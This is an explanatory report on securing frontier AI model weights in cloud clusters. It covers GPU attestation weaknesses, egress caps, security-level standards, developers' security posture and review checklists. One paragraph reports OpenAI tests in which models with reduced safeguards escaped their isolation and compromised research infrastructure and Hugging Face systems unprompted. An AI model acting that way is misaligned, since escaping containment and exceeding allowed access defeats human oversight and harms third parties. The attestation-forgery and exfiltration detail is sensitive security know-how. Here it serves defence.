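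A provider's signature shows that a machine is in the right building, but not that the staff there are honest. It also requires some of the trust in the provider that confidential computing was supposed to remove, because an intruder who steals the provider's signing key could sign for a machine elsewhere. The developer's own list avoids this problem, as long as every change to it needs two people's approval.

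The developer should also record which eight of the 336 GPUs belong to each server and reject any other combination. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged processor report with a GPU report from a different computer, and Nvidia's attestation check passed even though their workload had no protection. The attack worked because nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. Encrypted sessions between a genuine guest and its GPUs would prevent such a swap, but an attacker who can forge the processor's report may not be running a genuine guest at all.

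### The GPU's dependence on the processor

The GPU attestation failure illustrates a broader problem that Thiergart and colleagues raise in their draft SL5 standard. They object that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU instead of being controlled by the GPU itself. The GPU has its own identity key, signed firmware and firewall, but it takes its instructions from a driver inside the guest, and the CPU protects that driver. An attacker who can read and alter the guest's memory may therefore not need to defeat the GPU's defences.

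Even a GPU with native support for confidential computing depends on the CPU. The 2025 guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic separates chips with native support from chips that a protected program on the CPU has to guard. Blackwell is in the first group but still requires a processor with TDX or SEV.

The draft standard calls for a GPU that is its own security domain. The GPU would control which parts of its memory the host may access, and even an administrator with full rights on the host could not override these restrictions. The GPU would store its keys in a separate secure component and run only signed code. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the GPU would decrypt them.

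A compromised host could run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, so checking each piece of code is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues name two possible solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the CPU out of the trusted computing base. Its firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. The other is to combine many operations into a few larger programs (fused kernels) and verify that these can't leak data alone or together.

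Neither Ascend-CC nor fused kernels can easily replace a B200. Ascend-CC is designed for Huawei's Ascend chips, and developers can't add it to Nvidia's GPUs. Fused kernels don't require a chipmaker's cooperation, but developers would have to rewrite and reverify them as their models change. The kernels also address only the order of operations, so the GPU's memory protection would still depend on the CPU. New hardware features take years, so the draft advises developers to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

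Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the GPU's own protections work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study that tries to reconstruct Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Are the weights exposed in GPU memory?

Jain and colleagues, who developed a defence called CloakLM, argue that confidential computing controls access to the weights in GPU memory but does not encrypt them, so someone who probes the hardware or bypasses the firmware could still copy them. Nvidia's documents support the claim about encryption for the H100 and H200, and probably for the B200 too.

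But if the attacker has only the hypervisor, "exposed" is too strong a word, because the GPU's firewall still keeps the host out. Jain and colleagues did not test that protection. They used L40S GPUs, which have no confidential mode, and simulated tapping the PCIe connection. Their experiments therefore show what an attacker can do without confidential computing.

CloakLM scatters the weights across GPU memory in a random order, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. In about eight hours, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a copy of unprotected memory, but they could not rebuild even 64 MB when CloakLM was used. The memory comes in blocks of 2 MB, so 64 MB has 32 blocks, which can go in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders, too many to try. However, eight hours is a short test, because a thief who has copied the scrambled weights has years to find a better method.

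CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy. Jain and colleagues say it does not defend against an attacker who controls them, so it cannot replace confidential computing against an intruder in the hypervisor. It could make physically stealing weights from GPU memory more laborious, with almost no loss of speed in their tests. Their more useful warning here is that when several servers run one model together, a single server without confidential computing breaks the protection.

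### What remains protected

This table assumes that the developer serves the model on B200 GPUs and runs its own checking service and key broker.

| What the attacker has | Weights on running servers | Key to the stored weights | Best remaining defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor, with firmware up to date | Protected, if attestation covers everything the host supplies at startup | Mostly protected; side channels are a risk on older AMD processors | Ciphertext hiding and careful key-handling software |
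| The hypervisor and a firmware flaw | At risk, because the guest that controls the GPUs is no longer protected | Exposed if the broker accepts the flawed version | Minimum versions, mitigation bits and repeated attestation |
| The hypervisor and physical access to one of the developer's servers | At risk, though none of these attacks read a B200's memory directly | Exposed | Control over who opens servers, and inspection afterwards |
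| An attestation key from a server elsewhere | Protected | Exposed if the broker accepts any genuine processor | A list of accepted processors and GPUs |

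## Limiting how much data can leave the cluster

An intruder who gets past confidential computing may be able to read the weights, but still has to move them out of the cluster. The example model's weights take up one terabyte, so a limit on outgoing traffic can delay their theft for days or months. This is true even if the intruder has taken over the hypervisor, as long as they don't also control the limit.

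The shortest possible transfer time is a simple division:

`time in seconds = size in bits ÷ permitted rate in bits per second`

A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, the rate in the example intrusion, an intruder could send them out in about 13 minutes. The transfer would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

These times are too optimistic for planning, because a thief may not need every bit. RAND points out that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, which would halve the example model to 500 GB. Part of a model might also be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less. A tenth of the example model is 100 GB, which could leave in 80 seconds at 10 gigabits per second or in about nine days at 1 megabit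 per second.

### Where the limit has to be

The limit on outgoing data should be set on a separate router or firewall that all traffic leaving the cluster has to cross. An intruder with full rights in a guest can delete a firewall rule there, and one who controls the hypervisor can defeat a rule on the host, because the hypervisor passes the guests' traffic to the network. The separate device should refuse commands from the cluster, and its administrators need different accounts from those who run the hypervisors, because otherwise one stolen password could give an intruder control of both.

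At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. Nobody can speed up such a cable by changing a setting remotely. But the slowest common type of Ethernet runs at 10 megabits per second, so a lower cap needs a special device.

The cap has to apply to the combined traffic on every route out of the cluster, including backup lines, the management network, the servers' baseboard management controllers, the storage service that holds the encrypted weights, and any second internet link like the one in the example intrusion.

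A developer that rents virtual machines can't fully meet these conditions. Its firewall rules are settings in the provider's management plane, so they help against an intruder in one of the developer's guests but not against one who controls the provider's systems. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not offer the isolation that SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might. A developer that rents bare-metal servers can at least ask the provider to route all the servers' traffic through a firewall the developer owns.

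### What may leave, and by which route

A server that only runs a model needs to contact only the gateway (the servers that take users' questions and return the answers), the key broker, the log server and a source of updates. The firewall should block connections to every other destination and raise an alarm at each attempt. The rules for cloud storage should name the developer's own storage accounts, since a rule that allows the provider's whole storage service also allows other customers' accounts.

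Weights should come in from storage over a fast link that carries almost nothing in the other direction, and answers should go out to the gateway over a separate, slow link. The slow link can have a lower cap because it carries only plain text. The gateway adds the web formatting, which can take up far more space than the text itself.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* takes this separation much further, in a design for serving models at SL5. The design divides the data centre into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND says developers could build such centres now with proven technology. But their software is fixed and their connections to the outside are limited, so RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

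Alarms should respond to the total volume over days and weeks as well as to sudden peaks. The developer can also compare the volume on the slow link with the total size of the answers the gateway recorded delivering. If the link carried 70 GB in a day and the answers add up to 50 GB, the other 20 GB needs an explanation.

Some large transfers are legitimate, such as those needed to set up the model in a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each full copy, and that no more than 20 people be able to make one. The firewall can then lift the cap on transfers to one destination for a few hours and restore it automatically.

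### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and describes them as experimental, unlike most of the more than 100 new controls. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also said that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

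To set a limit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. That is believable, and a developer would get this benefit even if its limit turned out to be too high.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the limits, but with the more modest aim of making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It also listed supporting controls, such as preventing anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter and rejecting sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even with valid credentials. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next report included the limits among ten controls, but Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying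 which.

None of these accounts gives the permitted rate, how long a theft would take, or which links the limits cover. Anthropic has a good reason to keep such details from attackers, but without them outsiders can't judge how much the limits achieve. All three reports say the protections aren't meant to stop state-backed attackers who specifically target the company. The August report adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

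In its May 2025 report, Anthropic also called the limits a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections. It thought such networks might eventually be necessary. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans, shows that the project originally included a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. The company mostly tested how much isolation slows its staff and did little work on physical security.

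### Choosing the cap

The right cap depends on how quickly the developer can notice a transfer and stop it. Turning the earlier formula around gives the highest rate at which the team would still be in time:

`highest rate = size in bits ÷ seconds needed to detect and stop the transfer`

| Time to detect and stop | If the thief needs the full 1 TB | If 100 GB is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.2 gigabits/s | 220 megabits/s |
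| 1 day | 93 megabits/s | 9.3 megabits/s |
| 1 week | 13 megabits/s | 1.3 megabits/s |
| 30 days | 3.1 megabits/s | 310 kilobits/s |
| 393 days | 240 kilobits/s | 24 kilobits/s |

At these rates the thief would finish just as the team stepped in, so the actual cap should be lower, perhaps by half.

The cap also has to leave room for the model's answers. Suppose each of the example cluster's 40 servers writes 5,000 tokens per second across all users, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The cluster then sends 800,000 bytes, or 6.4 megabits, per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second would leave some room for busy periods. Under that cap, 100 GB could leave in about 22 hours, so the developer would have to detect and stop a transfer well within a day, including at weekends. A team that checks its traffic records once a week would need a cap of 1.3 megabits per second to keep 100 GB from leaving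 between checks. That is about a fifth of what the service uses, so the team would have to check more often or serve far fewer people.

The time to detect the transfer matters most here, and it can be much shorter than the time to detect the intruder. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for 393 days on average. In that time, a link of 10 megabits per second could carry 42 TB, enough for 42 copies of the model. A cap without a working alarm therefore protects very little against such a group. To check the alarm, the developer can send a similar amount of harmless data out of the cluster and time the response. RAND's measures for SL4 include regular attempts to steal the weights, both automated and manual.

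RAND's suggested limits would slow a theft even if nobody noticed the transfer. At SL3, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year for researchers who run their own code on the weights. At SL4, the total data continuously leaving the protected area must stay below a set share of the weights' size, for example 5% per year. At that rate, an intruder who stayed for 393 days would get about 54 GB of the example model.

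The SL4 limit, however, is hard for a busy service to meet. For the example model, 5% per year is about 12.7 kilobits per second, or some 400 tokens per second, while the cluster generates 200,000 tokens per second. Even if every server counted as a separate protected area, each would output about twelve times its limit. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and on these numbers it suits stored weights and research systems much better than a commercial service.

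Developers should also be careful with RAND's SL3 examples. One allows each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. That adds up to as much as 600 GB a year, which is more than a complete 4-bit copy of the example model and far above the suggested 1%. A developer should set the yearly total first and then divide it among its researchers.

### Where a cap helps less

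RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work. Both views could be correct, but for different systems.

A cap on outgoing data is most useful when the model is large and sends out little data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a forum post that proposed the idea for servers that run models, compares a model's size with the amount of data its servers have to send. The example cluster sends its model's size in text about every two weeks. A service with 600 such servers would send that much every day, so a single cap for all of them would have to allow a terabyte a day. Separate caps for small groups of servers would help against an intruder in one group, but not against an intruder who controls every group. Images,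 audio and video require a higher cap, because a one-megabyte picture is as large as 250,000 tokens of text.

Output limits also protect smaller models less. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder could copy out a 30 GB model in under three days. RAND acknowledges that these limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

Data limits are hardest to apply to training clusters, which regularly save checkpoints and may send them to another site. Checkpoints are copies of the unfinished model, often several times the size of its weights. Copying a 5 TB checkpoint takes over an hour at 10 gigabits per second and more than a year at 1 megabit per second. If a training run spans several sites, the sites exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. The developer can treat them as one protected area, encrypt the links between them and cap the data leaving the area, but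 an intruder at any site can then reach the others without passing the cap. Each new site needs the same limits as the old ones, and the August summary of Anthropic's report mentions new computing capacity at providers with uneven security.

A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. RAND's measures include disabling USB ports and keeping storage devices out of rooms where people work directly with the weights. The cap also can't protect copies that are already outside the data centre. In May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers at some developers still had weights on their laptops.

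Finally, a cap protects only large amounts of data. RAND's report on algorithmic insights notes that the know-how behind a model can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The keys and passwords in the cluster are even smaller. If an intruder takes the key to the stored weights through a capped link, the developer has to rely on the limits around the storage service to stop the encrypted file from leaving the cluster.

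## Judging whether a cluster is secure enough

No cluster can keep out every attacker, so a reviewer needs to ask whether the cluster would stop a given class of attacker from copying a given model, and what evidence supports the answer.

### Choosing the attacker

The reviewer should choose an attacker class before studying the defences, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick one that the defences can already handle. For a frontier developer, the choice is usually between OC4 and OC5, the two state-backed classes, and depends on what a state would gain from the weights. That gain depends mostly on how far the model is ahead of models anyone can download, and on what it could do without its safeguards.

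Revenue from customers is a poor measure of that gain. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating a developer's own AI research. A model that automates research well could be worth an OC5 operation to steal, even if the developer never releases it.

Next, the reviewer has to examine every route to the weights, because small doubts about each one add up quickly. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that each of the three routes to the hypervisor is closed. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are closed is 0.9³, or 73%. With the same confidence about each of the nine categories of attack in RAND's 2024 report, the chance would be 0.9⁹, or 39%. The 90% is only an illustration, and real percentages would be guesses.

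The weakest evidence that a route is closed is a provider's assurance, and a written policy is only slightly stronger. Records from a day the reviewer picks show whether staff follow the policy, and a test on the actual machines shows whether the control works. All of this evidence goes out of date. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits capture one moment, while AI systems change constantly. Each piece of evidence therefore needs a date and a list of events that invalidate it, such as new firmware or a move to another building.

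### The available yardsticks

| Yardstick | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Virtualization and hardware isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels (2024) | Research report; binds nobody | All routes to the weights, for five classes of attacker | Suggested measures for each level; RAND doubted that standard clouds could offer the isolation SL4 needs |
| SL5 Standard | Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026; voluntary | Measures that take years to prepare, against OC5 | Air-gapped areas for weights; GPUs that can refuse access to the host |
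| NIST SP 800-239 | Initial public draft from July 2026; voluntary for companies | The computing environment only | Describes escapes, firmware threats and shared GPUs; suggests confidential computing but sets no pass mark |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Technical specification; voluntary | AI computing platforms, meaning hardware and basic software | Security functions built into the platform |

RAND's levels are the best starting point because they match defences to the attackers they are meant to stop. But Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, calls the recommended systems only "preliminary" benchmarks in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

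RAND has since worked on a more formal standard. The programme for a July workshop listed a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026). "SL3" could therefore mean either the measures in the 2024 report or the newer standard, and a provider that claims to meet it should say which one and supply the text.

The SL5 Standard is the most demanding of the four. It adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Its central idea is the Weight Enclave, a more restricted area inside a network that has no outside connections. Every system that reads the weights must be in an enclave, and each enclave must fit in one building. Only tested and signed programs may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. The rooms must follow US government rules for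 handling secret intelligence, with shielding against radio leaks, no wireless devices, and two authorised people present at all times.

The draft relies very little on hypervisors to protect weights. It allows virtual machines as one way to confine experiments that AI models write and run, but those experiments must stay outside the enclaves.

The example cluster could not meet this standard, however good its hypervisor, because it serves public users and the network in the draft has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for developers close to automating AI research, who would use their best models internally.

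For now, a claim to comply with the SL5 Standard would mean little. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, and sets no figure for the limit on outgoing data. It calls for organisations to test whether someone could take the weights but lets them choose how often. A company's own security chief certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They aim to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

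Despite its title, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* leaves out buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff, so it is little help with attacks that go through the provider's employees. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established standards. Public comments on the draft closed on September 25.

ETSI is a European standards organisation, and its specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Given its subject, ETSI's TS 104 033 is more useful for judging a server's design than for judging how a provider runs its data centre.

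A provider will probably offer older certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that these standards are sound but were not designed for clusters that train AI. For example, they assume that security equipment can inspect traffic at certain points, but the fast links between GPUs have no such points. They also don't adequately cover checkpoints. The analysis assumes that one company owns and uses the whole data centre, so the standards would have further gaps when applied to a shared cluster.

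Some laws do bind developers, but they don't specify how strong security must be. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. A developer could comply with either law and still be an easy target for an OC4 group.

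A developer could sensibly use RAND's scale to choose which attacker to defend against, and SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems as the basic checklist. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends starting from those controls and adding requirements for AI hardware. The SL5 draft is a good source of additions, even for a developer that doesn't intend to meet all of it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

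On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter, but Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 should stop criminal syndicates but not the state-backed groups in OC4.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The article also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

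According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because an outside assessor may miss good defences, though it may also miss weaknesses.

The objection doesn't affect the main point, which Anthropic has conceded. Faisal reports that Anthropic's August risk report places sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, outside the scope of its current safeguards. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to change this. A reviewer can therefore be confident that the company does not claim SL4. Whether its security is slightly above or below SL3 matters much less.

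OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. For an earlier Financial Times article on espionage, it said that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that article and describes what OpenAI and Anthropic do about spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and its stock market filing warns of applicants with false identities. These measures address insiders at the developer but not insiders at a cloud provider.

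OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A reviewer should therefore treat any guest that runs a model's own code as untrusted, even if no outsider has access to it.

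Outsiders have broken in as well. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Breaking into some of a company's systems is much less serious than copying its weights. But three people are a tiny team by RAND's standards, and AI tools may let attackers do more than RAND's 2024 classes assume for teams of their size.

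A model's abilities can also increase the protection it needs. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on December 2 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If a model can make such discoveries, a state would have reason to spend an OC5 budget on stealing it.

### The dispute over isolation and cost

People who want isolated facilities start from the attacker's abilities. An OC5 group will probably find flaws that no defender knows about, so a defence against it has to hold even when software fails unnoticed. Air gaps and hardware limits on outgoing data come closest to this. They take years to build, so a developer that waits until the threat is undeniable will be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the SL5 Standard, predicts that on the present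 path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Many of the same people want government help. A company can't read classified reports on who is targeting it, and it can't vet staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can. Rosen wants the companies to have access to classified threat assessments and government expertise. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the federal government should treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility rather than as a business decision. Competition strengthens the argument, because a company that slows down to protect its weights may lose customers to rivals that don't.

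*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 20 leaders and experts on what would improve AI security most. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, confidential computing fourth, public-private partnerships sixth and audit protocols seventh. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits and, as the paper discloses, could profit from several of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, but the ranking still reflects opinion.

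The other side emphasises the drawbacks of isolation. Rosen herself accepts that stronger measures could slow model development. Under the SL5 draft, a researcher who wants to change one line of a program that reads the weights has to wait until someone has tested and signed it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across several sites may become infeasible. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of idle computing power also complicates decisions about containing an attack. The 45-hour shutdown in the example intrusion would waste about 15,000 GPU-hours on the example cluster's 336 GPUs, and 900,000 on a training cluster with 20,000. If a security programme slows a developer so much that a less careful rival overtakes it, the rival will have the most capable weights.

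This side can also point to the known VMware intrusions, which did not require a VM escape. Separate administrator accounts, hardware security keys, fast patching and off-host logs would have made most of those intrusions much harder, and none requires a new building. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think established security controls can largely contain attacks by AI agents. That is a different threat, but their argument supports the same priorities.

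Ordinary hardening should come first, because an air-gapped building is a waste of money if its administrator accounts are poorly protected. But we can't conclude from the known intrusions that hardening is enough against a state, because intruders use the cheapest method that works. A group that can no longer steal a password may buy a VM escape or bribe a technician instead. Developers should therefore harden everything now, and isolate only their most valuable weights and the research that needs them. They should also soon make the decisions with long lead times, such as where to build and what to ask of chipmakers, because those keep SL5 possible without slowing anyone's work yet.

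Anthropic has tested how much isolation slows research by its own staff. Publishing detailed results would help both sides settle the dispute.

### Reviewing the example cluster

Suppose the developer plans to serve its one-terabyte model from 42 servers, two of them spares, on dedicated hosts under a cloud provider's hypervisor. The guests run in confidential mode, and the developer runs its own key broker elsewhere. The provider caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second. The developer has chosen OC4 as the attacker to defend against. The reviewer did not help build the cluster and has the authority to delay its launch.

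| Route | Questions for the provider | Evidence to demand | Test by an outside team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management plane | Who can command these hosts, and from which machines? | A list of accounts exported in front of the reviewer; login records for a day the reviewer picks | Start with one administrator's account and try to obtain a key or a copy of a guest |
| Escape from a guest | Which kernel does each host run? Is nested virtualization off? | Versions and settings for all 42 hosts; the date each one received its last urgent patch | Start with full rights in a guest on a spare host and try to reach the host |
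| Staff and hardware | Who may open a server? Who is told? | Repair records, compared with the times when servers were offline | Stage a repair and check that the server gets no key until someone has inspected it |
| Key release | Which firmware is installed, and when will the next update come? | New attestation reports from every processor and GPU | Request the key from machines that should fail, such as one with old firmware |
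| Outgoing data | Which links leave the cluster, including backup and management links? | A cabling plan, compared with traffic records | Send 100 GB of harmless data over each link and time the response |

The reviewer should check all the hosts instead of a sample. If two of the 42 hosts are unpatched and the reviewer inspects ten at random, the chance of missing both is 32/42 × 31/41, or 58%. Attestation makes a full check practical, because a program can collect and compare all 378 reports, nine from each host.

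Those reports have to come from the developer's own machines and answer a challenge the reviewer has just issued. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a proposal by the company OPAQUE whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a reviewer can't use it to judge a working cluster. The reviewer should also ask the chipmakers when they will move attestation to post-quantum signatures, since the NSA's warning may apply to the current ones.

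### What an outside team can and can't show

An outside team can't match the effort of an OC4 group. Five people working for four weeks provide 20 person-weeks, while an OC4 group of 100 specialists working for a year provides 5,200, or 260 times as many. If the small team starts from the internet and fails to get in, a reviewer learns very little about whether an OC4 group could.

The team should therefore start with access that an OC4 group could eventually gain, such as an administrator's password or full rights in a guest. On a spare host that holds no real weights, the provider could even give the team control of the hypervisor. The test then shows whether the next layer of defense works. Large providers sometimes allow such testing, as Google and Amazon did for L1TF Reloaded.

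"Passed a red-team test" has no agreed meaning yet. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier tests as the second most cost-effective priority in the field. Until those exist, the reviewer should read the full report and note where the team started, how long it worked and which systems the provider put off limits. The developer should choose and pay the team, and not pick the company that designed its defences.

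### Dividing the duties

The contract should name one responsible party for every task, because intruders benefit when each side assumes the other is watching. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover 18 areas of security from a model developer's point of view, so they are a useful starting list.

| Task | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
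| Patching hosts | Switches off a vulnerable feature within a day and patches within a week | Patches its own guests; raises the minimum versions in its key policy |
| Host and management logs | Sends copies as they are written | Stores them for two years and investigates anomalies |
| Opening a server | Gives notice and has two people present | Blocks the key until an independent inspection |
| Keys and release policy | Has no access | Runs the system in two places; requires two approvals for each change |
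| Outgoing traffic | Lists every link and enforces the cap | Sets the cap and compares traffic with the answers delivered |
| Suspected intrusion | Reports it within 24 hours and preserves evidence | Decides whether to presume that the weights are gone |

The reporting duty should cover the provider's whole management plane as well as the developer's hosts, since an intruder in the management plane could reach those hosts. The contract also needs to let the developer repeat the tests, and leave if the provider refuses to allow them. A small developer may not get all these terms from a large cloud company. The reviewer should record each refusal as an open route instead of assuming that the provider does the work anyway.

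### Findings that should stop deployment

Any one of these should keep the weights off the cluster until someone has fixed the problem and repeated the test:

- The key broker releases the key to a machine that should have failed.
- One person, at the developer or the provider, can obtain the key alone.
- A host runs a kernel or firmware with a known flaw that exposes guest memory.
- The provider won't identify the hosts or show which versions they run.
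- A test transfer finishes before anyone stops it.
- The logs contain a snapshot, account or connection that nobody can explain.

The developer can set a deadline for fixing other problems instead of delaying the launch. If the provider keeps logs for only 90 days, for example, the developer can start storing its own copies and launch on time.

Suppose the example cluster does well at first. The key broker refuses every bad machine, and all 42 hosts run repaired kernels. Then the outside team starts a 100 GB transfer on a Saturday morning. At 10 megabits per second it finishes in about 22 hours, and nobody reacts until Sunday afternoon, 30 hours after the start. The launch stops while the developer adds an alarm based on total volume and puts someone on call at weekends. In the second test, the team on duty cuts the connection after three hours, by which time 13.5 GB has left.

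Two weaknesses remain. An intruder in the provider's management plane could lift the cap, and the provider won't agree to have two people present whenever someone opens a server. The reviewer concludes that the evidence supports launching if the cluster must withstand OC3 attackers, or an OC4 group that controls only the hypervisor. It does not support launching if the OC4 group has also recruited a technician, so it falls short of the developer's requirement, which was to withstand OC4 groups without exceptions.

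The developer can serve a less valuable model from this cluster, or move the servers to a place where it controls the outgoing links and physical access. It could also accept the risk, but then a senior executive should sign a statement that identifies the route still open to intruders. If the developer later tells customers or a government how secure the cluster is, it should mention that route.
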